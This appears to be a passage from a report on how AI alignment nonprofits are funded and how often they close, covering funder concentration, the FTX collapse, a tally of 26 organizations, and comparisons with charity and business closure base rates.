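Every source of income takes work. Hager and Hung note that a nonprofit with skilled fundraisers doesn't automatically know how to write grant applications or sell things. A government contract can pay less than the full cost of the work, so the nonprofit has to cover the rest with unrestricted donations.

Adding donors takes more of the director's time. Suppose that applying to a foundation, reporting to it and answering its questions takes six weeks a year. The director would spend six weeks on this if one foundation gave the group $1 million, and thirty if five gave $200,000 each. In a group of five people, the director is probably also one of the better researchers.

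*Financing Canadian Charities* describes recent studies in which organizations with concentrated revenue had greater capacity. Chikoto and Neely had found the same earlier, and the relationship became stronger when they divided income into more categories, so the finding is less likely to be a result of crude measurement.

Some of the relationship could be arithmetic, though. Suppose a group receives $100,000 from each of three funders, and then a fourth gives it $1 million. Its income has more than quadrupled, and 77% of it now comes from one donor. In the data, the large grant would make the group much bigger and its funding more concentrated, even though the concentration didn't cause the growth.

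What helps a nonprofit grow may also make it less likely to survive. Investment theory implies that spreading income over more sources makes it steadier but lowers the expected total. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* found that this trade-off should not be assumed, and that the type of diversification matters. A small alignment group could reasonably accept one large grant to hire the staff it needs, even if this makes it more fragile for a few years. Refusing the grant just to keep its income evenly spread across donors would be hard to justify.

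### When the main funder leaves

How long a group lasts after losing a funder depends on its reserves and on how much of its income the funder provided. Suppose a group's income had been covering its costs, and it has enough reserves to pay for $R$ months of spending. If it loses a share $s$ of its income and cuts nothing, its money will last for

$$T = \frac{R}{s}$$

months. With six months of reserves, a group that loses 90% of its income has less than seven months to find a replacement. One that loses 60% has ten months, and one that loses 20% has two and a half years.

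The larger British charities that closed did tend to have smaller reserves, relative to their income, than the charities that survived. Of the closed charities with average income over £1 million, 85% had assets worth six months of income or less, compared with 45% of surviving charities of all sizes. Some of these assets, such as buildings, were hard to sell quickly, so usable reserves were smaller in both groups.

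Very little research tracks what happens after a particular funder leaves, or even counts funders separately. *The crowding‐out effect within government funding* (2019) is a partial exception. It examines diversification within a single type of income, where some government funding displaces other government funding.

If foundations behave similarly, a large grant could make an alignment group more dependent on its main funder. The grant increases that funder's share of the group's income, and other funders may decide that the group no longer needs them. Those funders may not come back quickly when the grant ends.

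Researchers could use American tax returns to get a rough measure of donor concentration. Most public charities have to show that a share of their support, normally at least a third over five years, comes from the general public. Money from a single private donor counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Suppose a charity raised $10 million over five years, with $8 million from one private foundation and $2 million from many small donors. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts, so the charity's public support is $2.2 million, or 22%.

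A low percentage therefore suggests that a charity depends on a few large donors. But money that arrives through another public charity usually counts in full, so one rich donor can look like broad public support. Charities also don't have to calculate the percentage in their first five years, which excludes much of the alignment field. Researchers could still use it to study older research nonprofits, and that study would come much closer to the question funders care about.

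### Who pays for alignment research

Coefficient Giving is still the field's most important philanthropic funder. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors and makes smaller grants, but some of its money came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy.

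Other money comes from governments and companies. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with contributions from several partners. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, also pays for technical safety research. Alignment groups can apply to these funders too, though many of the grants go to university researchers rather than independent nonprofits.

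Each funder's share of the money is hard to estimate reliably. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to map every AI safety organization for MATS, a research training program. The project estimated each group's staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The researcher couldn't work out where one advocacy group, with nine staff and a six-figure advertising campaign, got its money. Even complete spending figures wouldn't show how much of the money came from the same donor.

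Some organizations that look like separate funders also handle other funders' money. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, helps administer grants for Coefficient Giving. If a group lists both as supporters, the money from both could have come from Coefficient Giving.

Some frequent funders also held leadership or advisory roles in groups they supported. While compiling the map, the researcher noticed the same person in senior positions at four organizations, and learned that he had funded many groups in the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* doesn't treat this as improper, and a funder who knows the work well may be more patient when it goes slowly. But if such a person loses confidence in a research agenda, several groups could lose a donor and an adviser at the same time.

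Available funding is probably rising. According to its notes, the map is a snapshot taken just before the "incoming flood of 2026 funding". The notes don't identify the source, but founders and employees of AI companies are likely to provide much of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. How much of that will go to alignment research, and when, is far less certain.

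New donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could still leave several donors with less to give at once. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and other donors work at AI companies. A government research budget would be less exposed to that risk, though a change of minister could still end the funding.

### When funders leave together

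Three funders can be much safer than one, or hardly safer at all. Suppose a group has three funders, each with a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they leave independently, the chance that all three go in the same year is

$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%.$$

If they always make the same decision, it is 10%, exactly as if the group had one funder.

Real funders are probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an event that makes all three funders leave, and each funder may also leave for its own reasons, which brings its total chance of leaving to 10%. The table compares the three cases, assuming that the group replaces any lost funder before the next year begins.

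| How the funders decide | At least one leaves in a year | All three leave in the same year | All three leave together at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27% | 0.1% | 1% |
| With a 2% risk of a shared shock | 24% | 2% | 19% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 65% |

In the middle case, nearly all of the risk comes from the small chance that a single crisis makes every funder leave. Adding a fourth or fifth funder who would leave in the same crisis couldn't bring the yearly risk below 2%. Even with three independent funders, a group that needs at least two of them to keep going would run out of support in 2.8% of years.

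The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, is the clearest example of a shared shock in this field. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his colleagues paid for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and included AI safety among its priorities. By the end of June, the fund had committed about $132 million in grants and investments across all its areas. Its staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund would probably not be able to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

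A group that had hired people relying on an FTX grant could suddenly be unable to pay them. The bankruptcy estate could also try to recover money the group had already received, to repay FTX's creditors. The Alignment Research Center later decided to return a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation.

The collapse also affected groups that had never taken money from FTX. Open Philanthropy, which now had to expect requests from groups that had lost FTX funding, paused most new commitments in the program that included AI safety while it considered how much more selective to be. Shares in Meta, the source of much of the Good Ventures fortune, also fell by about 64% during 2022. They recovered by the end of 2023, but a group with six months of reserves couldn't wait that long.

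A group with grants from both FTX and Open Philanthropy might have seemed well diversified in June 2022. By December, FTX had collapsed and Open Philanthropy had become more cautious. Choi found a similar but milder effect among nonprofits between 2004 and 2012. Diversification made their revenue less volatile in normal times but helped less during the recession. Choi studied types of income, several of which fall at once in a recession, and the same seems likely to be true of donations from different donors.

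Funders can also make the same decision because each tries to learn from the others. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and ran out of money in 2023 while waiting for a decision. One individual donor could have funded it for a full year but hesitated, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and must be delaying because it had found a problem with the application.

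The fund had delayed its decision on AI Safety Support's application because it was short of money. It would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the fund's usual standard. AI Safety Support's head learned this a few days after announcing an indefinite pause, too late to tell a donor who might have given if the delay hadn't discouraged them. Money wasn't the only reason for the pause. The head was also burnt out and didn't want to be running the project when it next needed funding.

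The donor's inference was understandable. Suppose half of all applicants deserve funding, and a fund with plenty of money delays its decision on 20% of the good applicants and 60% of the weak ones. Out of 100 applicants, 10 good ones and 30 weak ones would be delayed. Only a quarter of the delayed applicants would deserve funding, so a donor would be right to become more doubtful after seeing a delay. But if the fund is short of money and delays everyone equally, half of the delayed applicants deserve funding, and the donor learns nothing about an applicant from the delay.

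This kind of mistake could spread. If a second donor holds back because of the fund's delay, a third may notice that neither has given and become even more doubtful. It would then look as if three donors had independently decided against the group, when nobody had found anything wrong with its work. Alignment research is especially vulnerable because it is hard to judge and there are few experts to ask, so donors have good reason to watch each other.

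## What has happened to alignment organizations so far

Only one of 26 alignment organizations that opened by the end of 2024 had definitely closed by October 7, 2026, according to an original tally. Three had become companies, one had moved mainly into policy and outreach, and two were hard to trace. The other 19 seemed to be operating. The tally probably undercounts closures, because a small group that closed quickly is easy to miss.

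### Published counts of the field

Most published counts measure the field's size and growth. In September 2025, roughly 600 people were doing technical AI safety work and about 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical organizations had grown by about 24% a year since 2010.

All of these figures are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 49 non-technical organizations with 500 staff, while another version of the count has 45 organizations with 489 staff. The list of technical organizations has 70 entries, but Apart Research appears twice. Academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organization are mostly missing. Including broad institutes can also inflate the staff count. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was counted as having 25 staff, but someone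 who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

Only three of the 70 technical entries have a closing year, and one of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still exists.

An older database, AI Watch, covered 155 organizations when Rice last updated it in June 2024. It lists 9,061 jobs that people have held at these organizations. About 12% of the jobs lack a start date, and 68% lack an end date. Some jobs have no end date because the person still held them, but it is also much easier to find an announcement that someone joined an organization than a record of when they left. It is likewise much easier to find out when an organization opened than when it closed.

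MATS plans to publish a fuller census later in 2026, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*. Even a perfect census wouldn't give a closure rate, because someone would still have to check what had happened to the same organizations a few years later.

### Which organizations count

The tally covers nonprofits and university institutes that opened by the end of 2024 and have mainly done technical alignment research. Such research includes theory, AI control, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous behavior. The tally also includes projects under a fiscal sponsor. Small groups don't always state their legal form, so the tally counts them as nonprofits unless there is some sign that they are companies.

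Companies, government bodies and the research groups of individual professors don't qualify. A professor's group usually moves with the professor. David Krueger's lab, for example, moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and it would be odd to record that as one closure and one founding.

Each organization has one of seven outcomes: active, closed, merged or absorbed, converted to a company, mission changed, dormant, or unknown. An organization counts as active if it had an estimated two or more staff in 2025 and was listed in a public directory of the field in March 2026, which is a fairly low bar. A spin-off counts as a newly founded organization, and its parent is still counted.

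### Five departures and one split

The only confirmed closure is the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed on April 16, 2024. The company AE Studio's guide to the field, *Who's Actually Preventing the Paperclip Apocalypse?*, also gives 2024 as the year it closed. The institute worked on ethics and strategy as well as technical alignment, so it counts toward the tally only if the rule is read loosely.

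MIRI changed its mission in the same year and now works mainly on policy and public outreach.

Ought studied how AI systems could help people reason well. In September 2023 it spun off Elicit, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that makes an AI research assistant. This was legally a spin-off, but Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit and most of its staff moved there, so the tally lists it as a conversion.

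Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It was then about two and a half years old, judging by its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). In its announcement, Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work.

Luthien, which turns AI control research into usable products, announced a similar conversion in 2026. It had joined a startup program that accepts only for-profit companies, and it found grant cycles too slow.

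The clearest example of a split is METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. By 2025, METR had about 31 staff and the Alignment Research Center had about four.

### The tally

The "years" column shows how many organization-years each organization adds to the total. It is the year of exit minus the year of founding, or 2026 minus the year of founding for active groups, so it can be wrong by up to a year. The founding years of some smaller groups are also approximate.

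| Organization | Founded | Outcome | Years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Mission changed, 2024 | 24 | 2026 directory |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Closed, 2024 | 19 | AE Studio |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Active | 10 | 10 staff; 2026 directory |
| Ought | About 2018 | Converted to a company, 2023 | 5 | *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* |
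| Redwood Research | 2021 | Active | 5 | 10 staff; 2026 directory |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Active | 5 | 4 staff; 2026 directory |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Active | 4 | 5 staff; 2026 directory |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Active | 4 | 15 staff; 2026 directory |
| Dovetail Research | 2022 | Active | 4 | 5 staff; 2026 directory |
| Cavendish Labs | About 2022 | Unknown | – | 2026 directory only |
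| METR | 2023 | Active | 3 | 31 staff; 2026 directory |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Converted to a company, 2026 | 3 | Apollo Research |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Active | 3 | 8 staff; 2026 directory |
| Cadenza Labs | 2023 | Active | 3 | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group, Prague | 2023 | Active | 3 | 5 staff; 2026 directory |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | 2023 | Active | 3 | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
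| Orthogonal | 2023 | Unknown | – | 1 staff; 2026 directory |
| Transluce | 2024 | Active | 2 | 15 staff; 2026 directory |
| Palisade Research | 2024 | Active | 2 | 6 staff; 2026 directory |
| Aether | 2024 | Active | 2 | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
| Contramont Research | 2024 | Active | 2 | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
| Compassion in Machine Learning | 2024 | Active | 2 | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
| Simplex | 2024 | Active | 2 | 2 staff; 2026 directory |
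| Luthien | 2024 | Converted to a company, 2026 | 2 | Luthien |
| Truthful AI | Unclear | Active | – | 3 staff; 2026 directory |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Unclear | Active | – | 2 staff; 2026 directory |

The founding dates of Truthful AI and CORAL are unclear because the available years, 2016 and 2017, look too early. In June 2024, Rice still listed Truthful AI's leader, Owain Evans, only at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and Ought, and CORAL's Vanessa Kosoy only at MIRI and an Israeli nonprofit. Those years may be when Evans and Kosoy began the research rather than when they set up the organizations.

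The other 22 organizations with a known outcome add up to 112 organization-years, with one closure:

$$\frac{1}{112} \approx 0.9\% \text{ a year}.$$

The four other exits bring the total to five, or about 4.5% a year. The tally has no mergers and no confirmed dormant groups.

With only one closure, small changes to the rule can change the closure rate a lot. Leaving out the Future of Humanity Institute, on the grounds that alignment wasn't its main work, gives no closures in 93 organization-years. If Cavendish Labs and Orthogonal have both closed, there are three closures in at most 119 organization-years, or about 2.5% a year. Adding the NYU Alignment Research Group, a professor's group that may have ended in 2024, would make it four in 121, or 3.3%.

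MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute account for 43 of the 112 organization-years. About 45 of the 112 fall before 2021, and no organization in the tally left during that time. This is probably because people remember the early groups that lasted and have forgotten some that didn't, though the early field may instead have been unusually stable. Since 2021 there has been one closure in about 67 organization-years, or 1.5% a year, and all five exits have happened since 2023.

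### Looking for forgotten groups

Older lists can include groups that a current directory would omit. The undated *List of AI safety organizations* has 32 names. It probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, because it includes both Timaeus, which opened in 2023, and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Twenty-five of the 32 were still in the directory under the same name in March 2026. Of the seven that were not, only the Future of Humanity Institute is confirmed to have closed. Obelisk, an AI research program at the Astera Institute, seems to have continued under another name. Scale, a large AI company, probably never fit well in a directory of safety groups. The other four are Leap Labs, Encultured AI and two institutes that study AI ethics.

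Leap Labs and Encultured AI were both companies, so neither belongs in the tally. Encultured AI planned to make a video game in which researchers could test alignment ideas. Its current status is unknown.

The 25 names that remained include Ought, most of whose staff had left for Elicit more than two years earlier, and the NYU group that may have ended in 2024. A directory entry can easily outlast the organization it describes, so some of the 19 active groups in the tally may be doing very little.

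The old list also allows a fairer test, because it was compiled before anyone knew what would happen to the organizations on it. Nine of them meet the tally's rule and were still doing alignment work as nonprofits or university institutes at the start of 2024. Since then, one has closed, one has become a company, one has changed its mission and six have remained active. That is one closure in about 19 organization-years, or 5% a year, which is several times the main estimate. But the one closure was the Future of Humanity Institute, and if it had closed six months earlier, it would have fallen outside the test period and the rate would have been zero.

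Name changes can look like closures too. FAR.AI used to be called the Fund for Alignment Research, and the Foundational Research Institute in Rice's database is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Some of the groups that have been forgotten never did research. Road to AI Safety Excellence, for example, tried to build an online course for new researchers and stopped in 2019.

### Catalyze Impact's first cohort

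Catalyze Impact helps people start AI safety organizations by matching co-founders and giving them mentoring and access to seed funding. Its first incubation program, in London in the winter of 2024–25, involved eleven organizations. At least seven were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, and three were companies.

| Organization | Planned work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | AI control products | Converted to a company |
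| Lyra Research | Automated safety research | Unknown |
| Unnamed startup | Tools for alignment researchers | Unknown |
| Wiser Human | Testing AI control methods | Unknown |
| Anchor Research | Testing AI systems over days or weeks | Unknown |
| Live Theory | New research methods | Unknown |
| Aintelope | Alignment inspired by biology | Unknown |
| TamperSec | Security hardware for AI servers | Unknown |
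| Netholabs | Brain emulation | Unknown |
| More Light | Protection for whistleblowers | Unknown |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for AI company staff | Unknown |

By March 2026 Luthien was the only one in the directory under its own name. This is weak evidence that the others had closed. Netholabs planned to begin by recording the brains of mice, so there was little reason to list it in a directory of AI safety groups. Lyra's plans closely resemble those of Coordinal Research, which was in the directory, so Lyra may have merged or changed its name.

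Luthien is the only member of the cohort in the main tally. The others were companies, planned different work or had no clear founding date before 2025.

The cohort is still useful because Catalyze Impact published the whole list before anyone knew which organizations would last. Emailing the founders of eleven organizations would settle most of the unknown outcomes in a week. Conversions from nonprofit to for-profit may be more common than closures, since three of the seven nonprofits said at the start that they were exploring for-profit options or might soon be open to them.

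### Support and policy groups

Organizations that train or support researchers, or work on policy, need a separate count because their work and some of their funders are different. Three have clearly closed.

Road to AI Safety Excellence was the earliest to close. AI Safety Support shut down in July 2023, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for laws on catastrophic AI risks, closed in 2025. It attributed its closure to internal mistakes, such as poor hiring decisions, and to funders who preferred research to advocacy.

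AI Impacts, which MIRI runs, is active. It studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. The Centre for the Governance of AI is also active. It began inside the Future of Humanity Institute but left before the institute closed.

A closure rate can't be calculated from these five groups, since three were included only because they had closed. Calculating one would require a list of all the alignment groups that existed in a given year, such as 2022, and what happened to each.

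Some of AI Safety Support's work also continued after it closed. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* asked whether its online chat community for alignment researchers would continue, and was told that there was no need to shut it down, though it would be good to find a new owner. The community was still running in 2026.

### What the tally is likely to miss

Groups that closed before anyone listed them are the largest gap. Suppose five alignment nonprofits each lasted two years and left no trace. Including them would add five closures but only ten organization-years, and the rate would rise from 0.9% to

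$$\frac{6}{122} \approx 4.9\% \text{ a year}.$$

Counting overlooked active groups would lower the closure rate, but it takes many of them to offset a few overlooked closures. Twenty more groups, each active for three years, would bring the rate in this example back down only to about 3.3%. Active groups can also add themselves to a directory, which closed groups usually have nobody left to do.

Informal efforts are even harder to track. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes finding a huge number of websites that someone apparently started in a weekend and then abandoned. They have a contact address and a statement about how serious the problem is, but no later activity. Most were probably never organizations in any useful sense, so the tally leaves them out. Inactive websites are also weak evidence that a group has stopped, since the page's example of an abandoned site turned out to belong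 to a group that may be working quietly.

Tax records wouldn't fill these gaps. Apollo Research was under a fiscal sponsor until 2026, and Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status when it decided to convert. A study using the methods behind the national closure rates would probably have missed both organizations and their conversions.

A better approach is to ask the people involved, because a group that keeps its work private can easily be mistaken for one that has closed. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of the research firm Arb Research, separates work that has stopped from work that has merely produced nothing public in the past year. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers checked most of these cases with people from the projects and put the inactive ones in a "Graveyard".

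However, a reader pointed out that some titles the review listed under one research agenda sounded plausible but didn't match any real publication, probably because of the AI tools used to compile the review. The tally's staff estimates also began with an AI search tool, but the person who made them then visited each organization's website.

The review tracks research agendas rather than organizations, and an agenda can continue after its main organization drops it. MIRI was for many years the main organization working on agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents. It has since turned to policy, but the review still found ten pieces of work on the subject from the year to November 2025. Closures and changes of mission are therefore an imperfect measure of how much research has been lost.

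Finally, the field's rapid growth keeps its organizations young. If the number of organizations grows by 24% a year and none of them close, the share under five years old is always about

$$1 - 1.24^{-5} \approx 66\%.$$

The same calculation gives about a fifth for the nonprofit sector as a whole, where new organizations add 4% to 5% to the total each year. The median active alignment group in the tally is only three years old.

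Young organizations generally close more often than old ones but may be safe until their first grant runs out, so youth can raise or lower the closure rate. Seven of the 26 organizations opened in 2024, and some may only now be reaching the end of that grant.

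## Whether alignment organizations close unusually often

The tally gives little reason to think that alignment organizations close unusually often. It records one closure in 112 organization-years, which is about the rate for charities of all ages, somewhat below the rate for new charities, and far below the rate for new businesses. But the record is short and probably leaves out some forgotten groups, so the true closure rate could easily be several times higher. Conversions into companies, however, look unusually common.

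### Closures compared with each base rate

The expected number of closures is the base rate multiplied by the number of organization-years. At 2% a year, 112 organization-years should produce about 2.2 closures. The alignment organizations had one closure, a little less than half the expected number (a ratio of 0.45).

The charity closure rates in the table come from three sources. Harrison and Oxley cover the whole nonprofit sector, Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) reports that 12% of new charities are gone after five years, and *Ben Carson on Nonprofit Failures* covers the 2005 cohort. The business closure rate is the ten-year average for the 2013 cohort.

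| Reference class | Rate per year | Expected in 112 organization-years | Observed ÷ expected | Chance of one closure or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charities, low estimate | 1% | 1.1 | 0.89 | 69% |
| All charities, high estimate | 2% | 2.2 | 0.45 | 34% |
| New charities, first five years | 2.5% | 2.8 | 0.36 | 23% |
| New nonprofits, 2005 cohort | 4.4% | 4.9 | 0.20 | 4% |
| New businesses | 10% | 11.2 | 0.09 | 0.02% |

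The tally shows fewer closures than a rate of 2% or 2.5% would predict, but at those rates chance alone would produce a result this low about a quarter to a third of the time. The tally is harder to reconcile with the 2005 cohort's rate, and nearly impossible to reconcile with the business rate unless many closures were missed.

The charity rates include every exit, but the one event in the tally is a closure, so the ratios for charities are too low. Closures were about half of all exits in the Minneapolis study, and halving the charity rates accordingly gives ratios of 0.9 to 1.8 for all charities and 0.4 to 0.7 for new ones.

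Half may still be too high for small young groups. For *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing (2020) interviewed the leaders of eight small mental health nonprofits in New York State, four of which appeared defunct in the tax data. Of those four, only one had clearly closed. Another was operating normally, one existed only on paper, and one had disbanded and re-formed under a new identity. But only eight of the twenty organizations Searing invited took part, and defunct groups may be less likely to respond.

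MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute distort the comparison with new organizations, because they were old for most of the time the tally covers. The other 20 groups had no closures in 69 organization-years. At the lower of the two rates for new nonprofits, one would expect 1.7 exits in that time, with an 18% chance of none. At the higher rate, one would expect 3.0, with a 5% chance of none.

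If those 20 groups had closed at the same rate as the 2013 business cohort at each age, we would expect 9.6 closures. The expected number would be higher using the rate for technology businesses. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) reports that only 74.9% of businesses in the information sector survive their first year. At that rate, five of the 20 groups would have closed in their first year.

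Some of the gap must come from how the tally found its groups, since a group that closed within a few months was unlikely to appear in any directory. The older list of safety organizations largely avoids this problem. It covers about 19 organization-years, in which we would expect 0.4 closures at an annual rate of 2%, 0.8 at 4.4% and 1.9 at 10%. The list has one closure, which is reasonably consistent with any of these rates.

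### The range of rates that fits the data

A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed one. Suppose that 3 groups close in 150 organization-years, a rate of 2%. An exact Poisson interval treats the number of closures, $X$, as a count of rare, independent events. Its lower limit is the expected number, $\mu_L$, at which three or more closures would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit, $\mu_U$, is the number at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

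$$P(X \ge 3 \mid \mu_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid \mu_U) = 0.025.$$

The solutions are about 0.62 and 8.77 closures. Dividing both by 150 gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 5.8% a year. Three closures in 150 organization-years would therefore be compatible with a field whose organizations rarely close, or with one that loses almost half of them every ten years.

The same method gives these intervals for different ways of counting alignment organizations.

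| What the count includes | Events | Organization-years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed closures | 1 | 112 | 0.9% | 0.02–5.0% |
| Closures without the two oldest institutes | 0 | 69 | 0% | 0–5.3% |
| Closures, if both untraced groups have closed | 3 | 119 | 2.5% | 0.5–7.4% |
| Closures, with five hypothetical forgotten groups | 6 | 122 | 4.9% | 1.8–10.7% |
| Closures among the nine groups on the older list | 1 | 19 | 5% | 0.1–29% |

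The intervals account for chance but not for missing groups, and adding five hypothetical closures changes the rate a lot. They also treat closures as independent. Alignment organizations share funders, so closures could come in clusters, and a decade with few closures might be a poor guide to the next. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows.

### Counting conversions and other exits

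Four of the five departures in the tally are exits, one by closure and three by conversion. That is 3.6% a year, with an interval of 1.0% to 9.1%. The fifth, MIRI's change of mission, doesn't count as an exit because MIRI still exists and a charity stays on the tax lists when it changes what it works on. The charity rates also count every exit, so this comparison is fairer than the one for closures.

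| Reference class | Four exits ÷ expected | Five departures ÷ expected | Chance of four or more exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charities, 1% | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3% |
| All charities, 2% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 19% |
| New charities, 2.5% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 31% |
| New nonprofits, 4.4% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 72% |
| New businesses, 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | Over 99% |

Alignment organizations seem to exit more often than charities in general, but about as often as new charities. Counting only the 67 organization-years since 2021 raises their exit rate to 6% a year. That is three times the 2% rate for charities in general, but 1.4 times the rate for the 2005 cohort of new charities.

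The founding year of the comparison group can matter even more than whether the group consists of old or new charities. *The End is Nigh* (Lecy and Van Holm, 2015) reports that 5.3% of nonprofits founded in 1992 had failed by 1995 (about 1.8% a year), against 24.3% of those founded in 2007 by 2010 (about 8.9% a year). Alignment organizations exit twice as often as the 1992 cohort but less than half as often as the 2007 cohort.

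The 2007 cohort went through a recession, and the new filing rule may have inflated its failure count. A charity founded in 2007 that never filed a return would have missed its third deadline in 2010.

The tally also includes exits that national data would miss. Of the four, only Ought's could have appeared as a charity leaving the American tax lists. A count using the same methods as the charity rates would therefore include at most one exit, and alignment organizations would look more stable than charities in general.

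The kinds of exit in the tally are more unusual than the number of exits. Most of the vanished charities that Hernandez Ortiz and Hager looked into had merged with another organization, while the tally has three conversions and no mergers. No national study gives a conversion rate. But if 2% of charities exited each year and a tenth of those exits were conversions, the expected number of conversions in the tally would be about 0.2, and three or more would occur by chance about one time in 600.

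This is the best evidence that alignment organizations are unusual, though it depends on a guess about other charities. It is also plausible, because investors may pay for tools that test or control AI models, whereas a food bank has nothing comparable to sell.

There is no reference figure for how often nonprofits change their mission. Tax lists don't record these changes, and studies that classify what happens to nonprofits, such as Searing's, don't give an annual rate. *Diversity in Nonprofit Entrepreneurship* (Kim, Andersson and colleagues, 2022) says that many nonprofits reorganize dramatically before they formally incorporate. This suggests that early changes of course are common, but the paper gives no figure.

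There is also no reference figure for how often organizations split. The tally has one clear split and one change of mission, each equal to about 0.9% a year, and nobody can say whether those rates are high.

### How little a sample this small can settle

Suppose someone wants to know whether alignment organizations close at 2% a year or 4%. The difference matters because about 82% of organizations would survive ten years at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

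Distinguishing a 4% annual closure rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 400 organization-years of data. With that much data, a 2% rate would produce 8 closures on average and a 4% rate would produce 16. If a researcher concludes that the rate is above 2% after seeing 13 or more closures, the test will detect a 4% rate about 81% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time when the true rate is 2%. Keeping false alarms below the usual 5% takes about 450 organization-years.

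With 112 organization-years, the researcher would need to see at least six closures before calling the rate unusually high, to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. If the true rate were 4% a year, six or more closures would occur only about 29% of the time.

The 19 active groups in the tally add 19 organization-years each year, so reaching 450 would take almost 18 more years if no new groups opened. If the number of groups kept growing by 24% a year, it would take about eight years. Searching for groups that closed before 2023 would add useful data much sooner.

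Even a few closed groups missing from the count could change the conclusion. If each lasted two years, two would raise the closure rate above 2%, and five would raise it above 4.4%. It would take 13 to reach the 10% rate for new businesses. Five seems quite possible, since many small projects leave little trace. Thirteen would mean that more than a third of all the groups had closed without being counted, which is less likely if the count is limited to groups with paid staff.

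### Youth and size

Alignment organizations are young, which should make closures more common. Harrison and Laincz found that charities exit less often as they age, and their data imply a yearly exit rate of 2.5% in the first five years and 1.2% after that. At those rates, the tally should include about 2.3 exits, compared with 1.3 if every group had the lower rate throughout. If charity data are a fair guide, youth adds only about one expected exit, because even new charities seldom exit.

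Charity data may understate how much being new raises an organization's risk of closing. According to Kim and colleagues, nonprofits had already operated for an average of 6.5 years, with a median of three, when they registered with the tax authorities. Projects that collapsed before registering never appear in the data as new charities. An alignment group that starts paying salaries in its first month has had no such trial period, so it may be more likely to close than a newly registered charity.

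Their size probably makes alignment organizations less likely to close than other young nonprofits. A research group with five staff is small for an employer but large for a young nonprofit. Kim and colleagues calculate that more than half of nonprofits have revenue below $200,000 a year, and that the average nonprofit is 40 years old by the time its revenue reaches about $425,000. If five researchers cost $150,000 each, their group spends $750,000 a year before paying for computing.

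Nonprofits with less than $100,000 in revenue in 2010 were three times as likely to close over the following decade as to grow into the next size category. Few groups in the tally are that small, while the 2005 cohort includes thousands of tiny organizations. This difference may partly explain why the groups in the tally have closed less often.

### Money that postpones closure

Plentiful funding could also explain the low closure rate. If donors are looking for more groups to support, even one with disappointing results may get another grant. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organizations to use it. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. That would support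 seven small groups for a year at $1 million each.

If this explanation is right, closures should rise when money becomes scarce. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 partly tests this. Of the 22 groups with a known outcome and founding date, nine already existed then, and none of them closed in 2023, though Ought became a company. But even at the 10% annual closure rate for businesses, only about one of the nine would be expected to close in a year, so it is not surprising that none did.

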